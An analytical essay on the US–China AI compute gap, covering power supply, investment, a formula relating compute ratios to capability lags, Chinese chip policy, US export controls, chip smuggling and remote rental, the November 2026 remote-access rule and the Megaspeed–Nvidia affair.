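China's greatest advantage in computing power is its electricity supply. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a power build-out that includes floating wind turbines as tall as a 73-storey building. China has also been adding about 100 gigawatts of coal capacity a year, and most of its coal plants run less than half the time. Rhodium Group calculates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice the American figure. Huawei's systems use about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so those 280 gigawatts would provide only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Rhodium Group thinks that would still be enough to match American compute if China had the chips.

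China doesn't have enough chips to use more than a small part of this power. OpenAI ran its 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts. At 2.5 times as much power per H100-equivalent, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would draw roughly 2.4 gigawatts, a fortieth of one year's new coal capacity in China. In the United States, power is the shortage, and data centres are waiting for grid connections and turbines. The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that American companies would still find enough power for the next few years, and that China's advantage would matter much more if the decisive advances came in the 2030s.

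America's biggest advantage is money. According to Aberdeen Investments, its large technology companies have spent more than $865 billion on AI infrastructure since 2022, compared with about $67 billion for Chinese ones. Aberdeen warns that the Chinese total may be too low because state-backed telecom companies do part of the building. According to Rhodium Group, American firms outspent Chinese ones on data centres five to one in 2022 and 2023 and ten to one in 2025. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed about as much to compute for 2026 as Alibaba plans to invest in AI over three years.

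Chinese companies also get less compute for their money. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that export controls had raised the price they pay for compute by about 60%. If that still holds, a Chinese company with a tenth of an American rival's budget gets about a sixteenth of the compute.

### From a compute ratio to a lag

A little algebra turns a ratio of chips into a delay. Let R be the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's, where effective compute means physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used on it. Suppose that on both sides it grows by a factor of g every year. The leader had the follower's present amount t years ago, when its own was R times smaller than now, so gᵗ = R. Taking logarithms gives:

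t = ln R / ln g

With a ratio of 6 and twelvefold growth, t is 1.79 / 2.48, or 0.72 years, which is nearly nine months.

The twelve is an illustration. It combines a fourfold yearly growth in chips with a threefold yearly gain from better methods. The growth in chips has good support. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million a year after that, or about fourfold each year. The world's stock of AI compute grew more slowly and tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The threefold gain from methods is an assumption and much harder to check, since companies keep their best methods secret and a new method may help with one task and do nothing for another. The result depends on it a good deal. The table gives the lag in months:

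| Compute ratio | Growth of 4× a year (chips only) | Growth of 9× (3× chips, 3× methods) | Growth of 12× (4× chips, 3× methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 15.5 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| 11 | 20.8 | 13.1 | 11.6 |

The last row uses a figure from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if Washington closed the remaining gaps in its controls. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and campaigns for those measures. Even if the estimate is right, raising the ratio from 6 to 11 adds only about three months to the lag at twelvefold growth. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, large changes in the number of chips change it only modestly.

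The formula assumes that both sides' computing power grows equally fast, which is probably not true at present. Nvidia's production for 2026 exceeds all the AI compute that existed at the end of 2025, while Huawei's would add less than a third to China's stock. China can keep its share only by importing, smuggling or renting much more. If the leader's chips quadruple in a year while the follower's triple, the ratio between them rises from 6 to 8, and the lag grows from under nine months to ten.

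It also assumes that both sides know the same methods. If methods improve threefold a year, a follower whose methods are six months old is behind by a further factor of √3, or about 1.7. That raises the effective ratio from 6 to a little over 10 and the lag to 11 months.

The assumption that both sides devote equal shares of their compute to training, by contrast, tends to overstate the lag. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and in 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A follower that has fewer users, or that can skip experiments because it knows what worked for someone else, can use a larger share to train its final model. If that share is twice the leader's, the leader's advantage in training compute falls from 6 times to 3 times, and the lag falls to about five months.

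The measured lags, mostly between four and eight months, are shorter than the nearly nine months that a national ratio of 6 implies. Chinese developers therefore seem to do somewhat better than expected from their chips, but the formula is so rough that a difference of a few months is weak evidence. The national ratio is also an imperfect guide because individual companies train the models, and what a company can do depends on the compute it controls.

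### Pooling the chips

In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI had 5% to 10%. A ratio of 5 to 10 gives a lag of 8 to 11 months if growth is twelvefold a year. The Chinese government could shorten that lag by taking chips from other Chinese users and giving them to a single project. The AI Futures Project supposed that China had 15% of world compute and put two-thirds of it, or 10% of the world total, into one national effort, while the leading American company had 15% to 20%. This would reduce the ratio to between 1.5 and 2 and the lag to two or three months, even if China gained no chips overall. The AI Futures Project itself forecast a lag of three to six months.

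By the end of 2025, computing power was less concentrated in the leading American companies than that. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about 9% of the world total, and Google DeepMind had 1.6 million, about 8%. A Chinese project that pooled two-thirds of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million would have had about 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI, and by the formula it would have had no lag.

Much of that compute would be hard to pool. Over a third of it is in other countries, where Beijing cannot requisition it. ChinaTalk also argues that large training runs on rented chips are ruled out by delays in sending data over such distances. That seems too strong, since a developer can do a whole run inside one foreign data centre and direct it from Beijing. A training run needs thousands of similar chips that exchange data constantly, but the chips in China are a mixture of Nvidia models and about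 a dozen Chinese designs, spread over many sites. They are also already in use, and to give them to one laboratory, the government would have to take them from the companies whose chatbots and cloud services it wants the rest of the economy to use.

The opportunity is also shrinking, because OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026. If its computing power also tripled, it would have around 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. To match that, China would need to pool more computing power than it had in total at the end of 2025.

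China is building shared computing infrastructure rather than a single project. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, reports that the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 includes a network to connect computing centres across the country. The Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI processors that began running in the summer of 2026, is on a similar network, the national supercomputing internet. Li writes that the cluster could meet 5% to 10% of the country's demand for AI output if used only for inference. A large state laboratory could in principle take over such a machine for training, but so far the network looks more like a power grid, with many customers drawing on common capacity.

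The AI Futures Project expected pooling to begin in 2026 and to be nearly complete by 2027. With a month of 2026 left, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are still building or renting separate data centres, Alibaba and Baidu are designing their own chips, and DeepSeek has taken state money without joining a state project. A secret programme is conceivable, but if it had absorbed two-thirds of the country's AI chips, those companies would have had almost nothing to train on, and they have kept releasing new models.

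### What the state pays for and what it asks in return

State money goes mainly into chip supply. The largest instrument is the third round of the national chip investment fund, Big Fund III, with $47.5 billion. Anthropic argues that such spending has achieved little at the frontier, since Beijing began it years before the export controls and its chipmakers are still stuck. That is true of advanced logic chips and HBM, but less so of the rest of the industry. CXMT's share of the world's capacity for ordinary memory has grown from 10% to over 16% since 2024, and its products are now two to three years behind the best. China's top five makers of chipmaking machines grew at an average of 36% a year over the seven quarters after mid-2024, while sales in China by the five leading foreign makers shrank slightly. Foreign companies still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market for these machines.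 CXMT's progress is the most relevant of these gains because HBM is made by stacking memory chips, but it will take years to increase the number of Ascend chips.

The evidence on subsidised power is thin. An opinion article in DC Journal mentions increased energy subsidies for data centres, which Beijing has an obvious reason to offer because Chinese chips use so much electricity. The subsidies can't be worth very much per chip. OpenAI's power figures and Huawei's 2.5-fold handicap imply that an Ascend 950 would consume about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost just under $1,000 a year, while Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the version of the chip with faster memory. Free electricity would reduce the cost of owning an Ascend but would not increase the number produced.

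In return, the government wants developers to use Chinese chips, which has delayed their work and raised their costs. Epoch AI examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Much of the trouble lies in software. CANN, the programming system for Ascend chips, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Software greatly affects performance, and two popular programs for running models differ almost fivefold in speed on the same Nvidia system.

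Beijing has also been slow to license imports of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, and Tom's Hardware suggests this may be partly to leave room for domestic suppliers. It finds that Chinese chips are becoming competitive for inference but still fall short for training. Demand has meanwhile pushed up their prices, so developers whom the government steers towards Huawei now pay a fifth to a third more for chips that were already the weaker choice. Huawei's Ascend 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, and the older 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000, according to reports cited by TrendForce.

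This policy may help Huawei later. Nvidia's software became good partly because the most demanding AI companies kept finding its faults, and Huawei needs similar customers. Chinese developers may be more useful to it than American ones are to Nvidia, because they publish more about how their models work. For now, though, the chip industry's interests conflict with those of AI developers. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow self-sufficiency. Anthropic chose the quotation to support its case for controls, but the executive had no obvious reason to exaggerate China's weakness.

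### Talent and better methods

DeepSeek's low training cost depended on a large stock of chips, although critics of chip counts usually cite the company as evidence that clever researchers need fewer. When its R1 model appeared in January 2025, reports put the training cost at $6 million, a tiny sum by American standards. The AI Futures Project replied that the real cost was probably closer to $1.6 billion. Both figures can be true, because the first is the rental price of the chips for a single final training run of the model underlying R1, and the second is roughly what DeepSeek's whole stock of servers cost. The final run was cheap because DeepSeek already owned many chips, a large share of them bought before the controls tightened, and could use them to find out what worked.

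DeepSeek's engineers were still very good. The AI Futures Project accepts that R1's performance for its price was remarkable, but cites comparisons in which Western models from about the same time probably did better on that measure. R1 is therefore evidence that a Chinese company could come close to the best American methods, but not that it had better ones.

China has four times the population of the United States and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering, although American companies recruit from the whole world. The AI Futures Project says that even if China had two to four times as much talent, this would matter little compared with its shortage of compute. It bases this on a model of AI research in which a thousandfold increase in researchers, all as good as today's best, makes progress only 25 times faster, because they have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

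Under that model, extra researchers help more than the AI Futures Project's wording suggests. If research speed rises with a fixed power of the number of researchers, and a thousandfold increase in researchers makes work on methods 25 times faster, the power is about 0.47. Doubling the researchers would then speed up the work by about 40%, and quadrupling them would nearly double its speed. If methods normally improve threefold a year, China could make up for a sixfold shortage of chips in roughly two to four years with that many more researchers. But it would need as many chips for experiments as the Americans have, and it would have to keep every discovery secret.

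Anthropic calls better methods a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it. If DeepSeek finds a way to train twice as efficiently, its chips can do the work of twice as many. Once American companies learn the method, their chips gain equally, and the ratio of effective compute returns to what it was. American companies tend to learn DeepSeek's methods soon because it publishes much of its research. Finding the next method takes experiments, and the company with more chips can run more of them. The AI Futures Project points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, which suggests that its managers think chips are the scarcer input.

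This argument is strongest for a country that wants to take the lead. A follower can avoid much of the compute that the leader used on failed experiments, because it can read papers, hire people who know what worked and study the leader's finished models. Recent history fits this better than it fits a rule that capability depends only on chips. Between 2023 and 2025 the American advantage in yearly data-centre spending doubled, from 5:1 to 10:1. If the ratio of compute had also doubled, the formula would have added more than three months to the lag. Instead, Chinese developers narrowed the gap in capability. Rhodium Group attributes this to their own innovations in methods, evasion of export controls, loopholes in those controls and training on the outputs of American models, but nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

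## Export controls on chips and the ways round them

According to ChinaTalk, smuggled chips and chips rented in other countries supply more than half of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Renting chips abroad was generally legal until November 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted it during a scandal over Nvidia's links with a cloud company in Singapore. The US government has changed the controls almost every year since 2022, often because buyers or sellers had found a way round the previous version.

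### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grades chips mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Exporters need a licence to send China a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

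At first, the rule applied only to chips that also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that were still powerful but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added a limit on performance per square millimetre, to stop sellers from supplying the same computing power through a larger number of small chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400, half the limit. The rule restricted arithmetic performance but not memory speed, and the H20's fast memory suits it to inference.

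The controls also cover the machines that China needs to make its own chips. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to supply tools to Chinese factories that make advanced logic or memory chips, and American engineers have needed one to help run those factories. Japan and the Netherlands, home to the other leading toolmakers, brought in similar rules in 2023. In December 2024 BIS restricted more kinds of equipment, along with high-bandwidth memory. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the stated goal was to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips for AI.

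Most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan and South Korea, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would achieve little. The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or machines. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so TSMC needs an American licence to make an AI chip for Huawei.

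TSMC also has to know who its customers really are. In 2024 a research firm took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die from TSMC, which had apparently made it for a different Chinese designer. BIS responded in January 2025 by telling factories to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. A factory can overcome the presumption if, for example, an approved packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be a restricted AI chip. The November 2026 rule narrows these options for designers in certain countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

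BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that sellers may not supply without extra licences. According to a Federal Register notice, a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides whom to list. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens American security or foreign policy, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. BIS added 140 names in December 2024 alone. A listed buyer can get round the restrictions by registering a new company under a different name.

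How much a licence requirement restricts trade depends on how officials treat the applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse nearly all, and under "case-by-case review" they may approve some. The government can therefore open or close the Chinese market for a chip without changing the thresholds.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools sent to China |
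| October 2023 | BIS closes the gap that allowed the A800 and H800, and requires licences for Chinese-owned companies abroad |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and more tools, and adds 140 names to the Entity List |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of the H20 |
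| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July and August 2025 | The administration allows the H20 again, in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 to China, with 25% going to the government |
| January 2026 | BIS moves H200-class chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and tightens controls on five more countries |

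BIS's January 2025 rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would also have controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. The November 2026 rule formally abolishes most of that framework, including the legal category for weights.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions for selling the H200. This time BIS limited memory bandwidth as well as processing performance. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

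A seller's total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could send China 500,000. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so that would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. Alibaba therefore had some hope of getting a licence to install H200s in Shanghai, where Washington could never get them back, but not in its own data centre in Malaysia. If it rented another company's H200s in Malaysia, the rental itself needed no licence.

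### Buying ahead

The simplest way round a control is to buy before it takes effect. Chip rules take months to prepare, and lawyers, lobbyists and reporters usually hear about them early. Nvidia's special versions for China gave buyers more time. Chinese companies were thus able to legally build up the 460,000 H100-equivalents of foreign chips in ChinaTalk's count, about half of them H20s, and the 13 million stacks of foreign memory that Huawei has been using up.

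A stockpile of chips loses value quickly. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a stockpile that made up 6% of the total at the start of the year would have made up 2% by the end. In May 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. By November 2026 Tencent was relying partly on foreign data centres, and Lau was warning of delays.

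Chinese companies again tried to get ahead of US controls that month. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters story of November 12 that cited three unnamed people. One large Chinese cloud company had discussed securing foreign capacity before Washington acted, and others had already contacted data-centre operators. This probably helped them little, because the rule issued four days after the story also applies to existing rentals.

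### Smuggling through third countries

A smuggler needs a buyer the seller will accept. Typically, a company in Singapore, Malaysia or the United States orders servers and says it will use them or resell them locally. Once they arrive, it changes the labels or the paperwork and ships them to China, often through another country. The AI Futures Project estimates that the controls raised Chinese companies' compute costs by about 60%, which gives an idea of how much smugglers can make.

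ChinaTalk puts the smuggled total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI puts it at 660,000. Estimates for a single year are no more certain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had entered China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The uncertainty is large because analysts have to infer the scale of the trade from prices, customs data, interviews and Chinese companies' advertisements for restricted chips.

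Prosecutors have found only part of the smuggling. In a Texas case that the Justice Department announced in December 2025, a businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling offences in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, in a much larger case. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of a plan to divert them to China, and that the conspirators set up dummy servers for inspectors to look at. If each chip and its share of the server cost $35,000, an illustrative figure, $2.5 billion would buy about 70,000 chips. Even if all of them reached China, that would be about a sixth of ChinaTalk's estimate.

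Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Officials can now ask who will use the chips before the chips are shipped. Shipments to companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if exporters report them monthly, so American cloud companies can keep building data centres in these countries. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that the Commerce Department may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

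The rule should make smuggling through those five countries harder, but smugglers can switch to other countries, and it doesn't affect chips already in China. It also wouldn't have stopped the US buyer in the Texas case, because a domestic sale needs no export licence.

### Renting abroad

For a Chinese developer, renting chips abroad is more convenient than smuggling them in. An operator in Malaysia, for example, borrows money, buys Nvidia servers and signs a contract with a Chinese company for several years of use. The customer's engineers log in from Beijing or Hangzhou, upload their data, train a model and copy the finished weights home. The chips never enter China, and they come with a warranty and the manufacturer's support.

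This was legal because BIS did not count providing computing power over a network as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces the policy to a BIS opinion of January 2009. BIS confirmed it in 2014, long before anybody was training frontier models on rented chips.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, estimates that Chinese companies are renting a million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure. It also cites a forecast, made before the new rule, that the number will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply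 about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Together, the two forecasts imply a Chinese total of over 8 million H100-equivalents, about three times what ChinaTalk counts today. Renting was therefore a way for China both to fill a temporary shortage and to keep pace with the growth in American compute.

BIS issued its remote-access rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. Its stated purpose is to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Agencies rarely say this about their own rules, and a Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted by Stan had never seen such a case before.

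The rule keeps most of the old definition of an export and controls the chips instead. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or a Chinese parent. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. An operator can't avoid this by buying chips for another purpose and taking Chinese customers later, because a change of use also counts. Putting the chips in foreign-made equipment doesn't avoid it either. A foreign product with only a small share of American parts is normally exempt from American export law, but Morrison Foerster point out that this exemption does not apply here.

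Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, or roughly 200 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Training GPT-4 on 750 H100s would take ten months even if every chip ran at full speed throughout, and in practice chips run at perhaps half that speed. The limit is therefore enough for a small start-up's experiments but not for frontier training.

BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, but a Chinese company could still try to rent slightly less than the limit at each of many separate sites. This could work well for inference, because a small group of chips can answer each user's question without contacting the others. It would be useless for a large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

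There is also an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It covers some of the largest Chinese users of foreign data centres, and the chips used to recommend videos to TikTok users can often train language models too. BIS or the data centre operator would have to know what customers run in order to police the exemption.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from November 19, until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* gave Chinese companies some warning, citing two people familiar with the process who said the rule was nearly ready. But as Lau told investors, the rule leaves companies with less advanced compute regardless of when they started leasing. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its planned data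 centres abroad.

The rule depends on where the customer is based, not on whose model the customer runs, so an American or Indonesian company can still rent Nvidia chips and run Qwen or Kimi on them. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American cloud infrastructure therefore helps Chinese models spread and undermines the Trump administration's aim of having the world use American AI.

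### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get round the controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no sign that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

Whether Megaspeed broke the law depends largely on where the chips went. If they stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers used them remotely, the business was probably lawful under BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions. If Megaspeed sent servers on to China without a licence, that was smuggling. Even past rentals may now end up in court, because the November rule contains assertions about their legal status that Morrison Foerster call significant but contestable.

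Chinese companies may be able to get around export controls by obtaining restricted chips through intermediaries in other countries. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, was helping Chinese companies evade the controls. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

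Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* also recounts press reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed an Entity List designation for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were pressing for it. According to a headline in The Information, Huang's ties to Alice Huang "enabled" more than $7 billion in Chinese chip sales.

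These are allegations by officials, most of them unnamed, and by reporters. Beijing rejects the claim that Alice Huang was a spy, and Elon Musk and David Sacks, who have advised Trump on technology, have also cast doubt on it. The only official decision against Megaspeed came on November 23, when the Commerce Department added it and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List. That cuts them off from American technology, but as an administrative decision it does not establish that Megaspeed committed a crime. Nvidia reinstated Huang the same day.

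On December 1, members of the House of Representatives questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. He acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Two days later, he told a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Many analysts had long said the same, but it matters more coming from the head of the company that makes the chips.

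Jensen Huang did not concede that Nvidia had broken the law. In the written version, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China or would do so. He denied having believed that Megaspeed was such a customer or that Alice Huang was a Chinese agent, and he denied giving her confidential information. He also announced new compliance posts and a board committee on export controls, and described Fleet Intelligence, software Nvidia has developed to help detect smuggling.

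This defence rests on what Nvidia believed, which may not be enough. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoided learning the facts. So it matters what the Commerce Department told Nvidia about Megaspeed, and when. Gioino reports that a Republican senator has demanded the department's letters to Nvidia. Nvidia's position is much weaker if they contain specific warnings. But if the department had doubts about Megaspeed and did not share them, the failure was largely the government's.

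President Trump has publicly supported Huang. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance offered to have administration officials give Nvidia's board assurances about Huang's return. Congress is still investigating. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17, and senators have raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's directors.

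Nvidia has already become more cautious. It said in November that it was no longer shipping H200s to China, although the administration had approved some sales.

### What enforcement could do to the gap

Rhodium Group published two scenarios on December 2 that compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the remote-access rule, suppress smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200s, and the American advantage in 2027 is 12-fold instead of 6-fold.

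In the transactional scenario, Trump treats access to compute as something to trade. Chinese companies can keep renting American chips abroad, but only through large American cloud companies. The advantage peaks at 7-fold in 2027 and then shrinks. Rhodium Group considers closing off smuggling and unregulated renting necessary under both policies, so the transactional scenario would not restore the situation of early November.

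A rough check suggests that the 12-fold figure is plausible but would be hard to reach. If Chinese companies lost all the rented chips in ChinaTalk's count and nothing else changed, a ratio of 6 would rise to about 9.5. It would reach 12 only if the controls also slowed the growth of China's stock at home while American companies kept building.

For 2030 Rhodium Group varies one more assumption, which is how well China manages to expand its own chip production. The lags in this table come from the formula in the last section, at the same illustrative twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute:

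| Policy | Chinese chipmaking | Ratio in 2027 | Implied lag | Ratio in 2030 | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | stays weak | 12 | 12 months | 17 | 14 months |
| Strict | expands well | 12 | 12 months | 5 | 8 months |
| Transactional | stays weak | 7 | 9 months | 5 | 8 months |
| Transactional | expands well | 7 | 9 months | 3 | 5 months |

At twelvefold annual growth, a ratio of 12 puts the follower twelve months behind, about three months more than the formula gives for a ratio of 6. At ninefold growth, the lag would be nearly 14 months.

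The increase is probably more reliable than the total, because the formula already predicts a somewhat longer lag than the institutes measure. Adding three months to the measured lags of four to eight months gives seven to eleven months. Ahmed reports a forecast gap of up to nine months, which is in the middle of that range. However, Ahmed's analysts are also considering the American crackdown on distillation, so their forecast is not purely about chips.

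A wider gap would take time to appear. Chinese developers can probably keep using much of their foreign capacity until February, and the models they release in the first months of 2027 will come largely from training they have already done. Lau said the rule would probably affect the timetable for Tencent's next models. If the restriction works, its effects should appear in test results from about the middle of 2027. A continued four-month lag at the end of that year would suggest that Chinese developers had found other chips or that compute matters less than the formula assumes.

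Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy somewhere between the two, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and Trump's technology advisers keep changing. The November rule is provisional, and BIS is taking public comments on it until January 19, 2027. BIS can also grant as many or as few licences as the White House likes.

### Buying time or building a rival

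Supporters of the controls argue that delaying China is valuable even if it eventually makes good chips, because the next few years of AI development may matter most. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as a way to protect America's lead (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, takes a similar view.

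Critics reply that the controls force Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and its domestic rivals, which can use the money and experience to improve. The United States then loses the revenue and the power to threaten a cut-off later. The best-known critic is Huang, whose company, Nvidia, has more to gain from Chinese sales than any other. In his Senate statement he argued that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, though he also wanted Americans to get the best chips first and in the largest numbers.

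In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% at most. Lin complained that serving customers used up most of the available compute and left little for research. Lau said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Lau was explaining a possible delay to investors and so had a reason to blame Washington, but Liang and Lin made much the same point when they had no new rule to blame.

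In the same earnings call, Lau said all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips in the longer run, and that the domestic industry was progressing very fast. In September Alibaba called its Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. Chinese makers of chipmaking machines have also grown quickly under the controls.

This growth is real, but it isn't clear how much of it the controls caused, because Beijing would probably have pushed Chinese companies towards Huawei anyway. It set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first of these controls, and has discouraged companies from buying American chips even when Washington allowed it. In July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security holes in the chip. By September the regulator had told large Chinese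 companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for their market. In January 2026, as Washington was moving to allow H200 sales, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had been told to keep the chip out.

Critics of the controls are right that Huawei gained customers, because Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips and could no longer choose them. In the short run this doesn't help Huawei much. Memory shortages and SMIC's old machines limit its output, so extra demand mostly raises the price. Over five or ten years, higher prices can pay for new factories and better software, so the critics' argument is stronger for the 2030s than for 2027.

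Their point about leverage depends on the form of access. Once a chip is in Shanghai, Washington can't switch it off, though it can refuse to sell more. An American cloud company can see who its customer is and end the service the same day. If the purpose is to keep China dependent, renting through American companies achieves more than selling H200s. Yet the January 2026 rule eased sales to China and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned data centres abroad. The November rule went in the opposite direction and used the leverage that renting had created. Lau's reaction suggests that this leverage was considerable, but Washington can no longer threaten to cut off access once it has done so.

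China has leverage too, because it dominates the production of several materials that chip and weapons makers need. On December 3, 2024, the day after BIS announced its new equipment rules, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. BIS later extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Shortly afterward, in October 2025, Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which are used in magnets and many electronic parts. When Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, each side suspended its measure for a year. Beijing has so far called the remote-access rule "economic coercion". If it responds by restricting mineral exports again, it will hurt American manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI.

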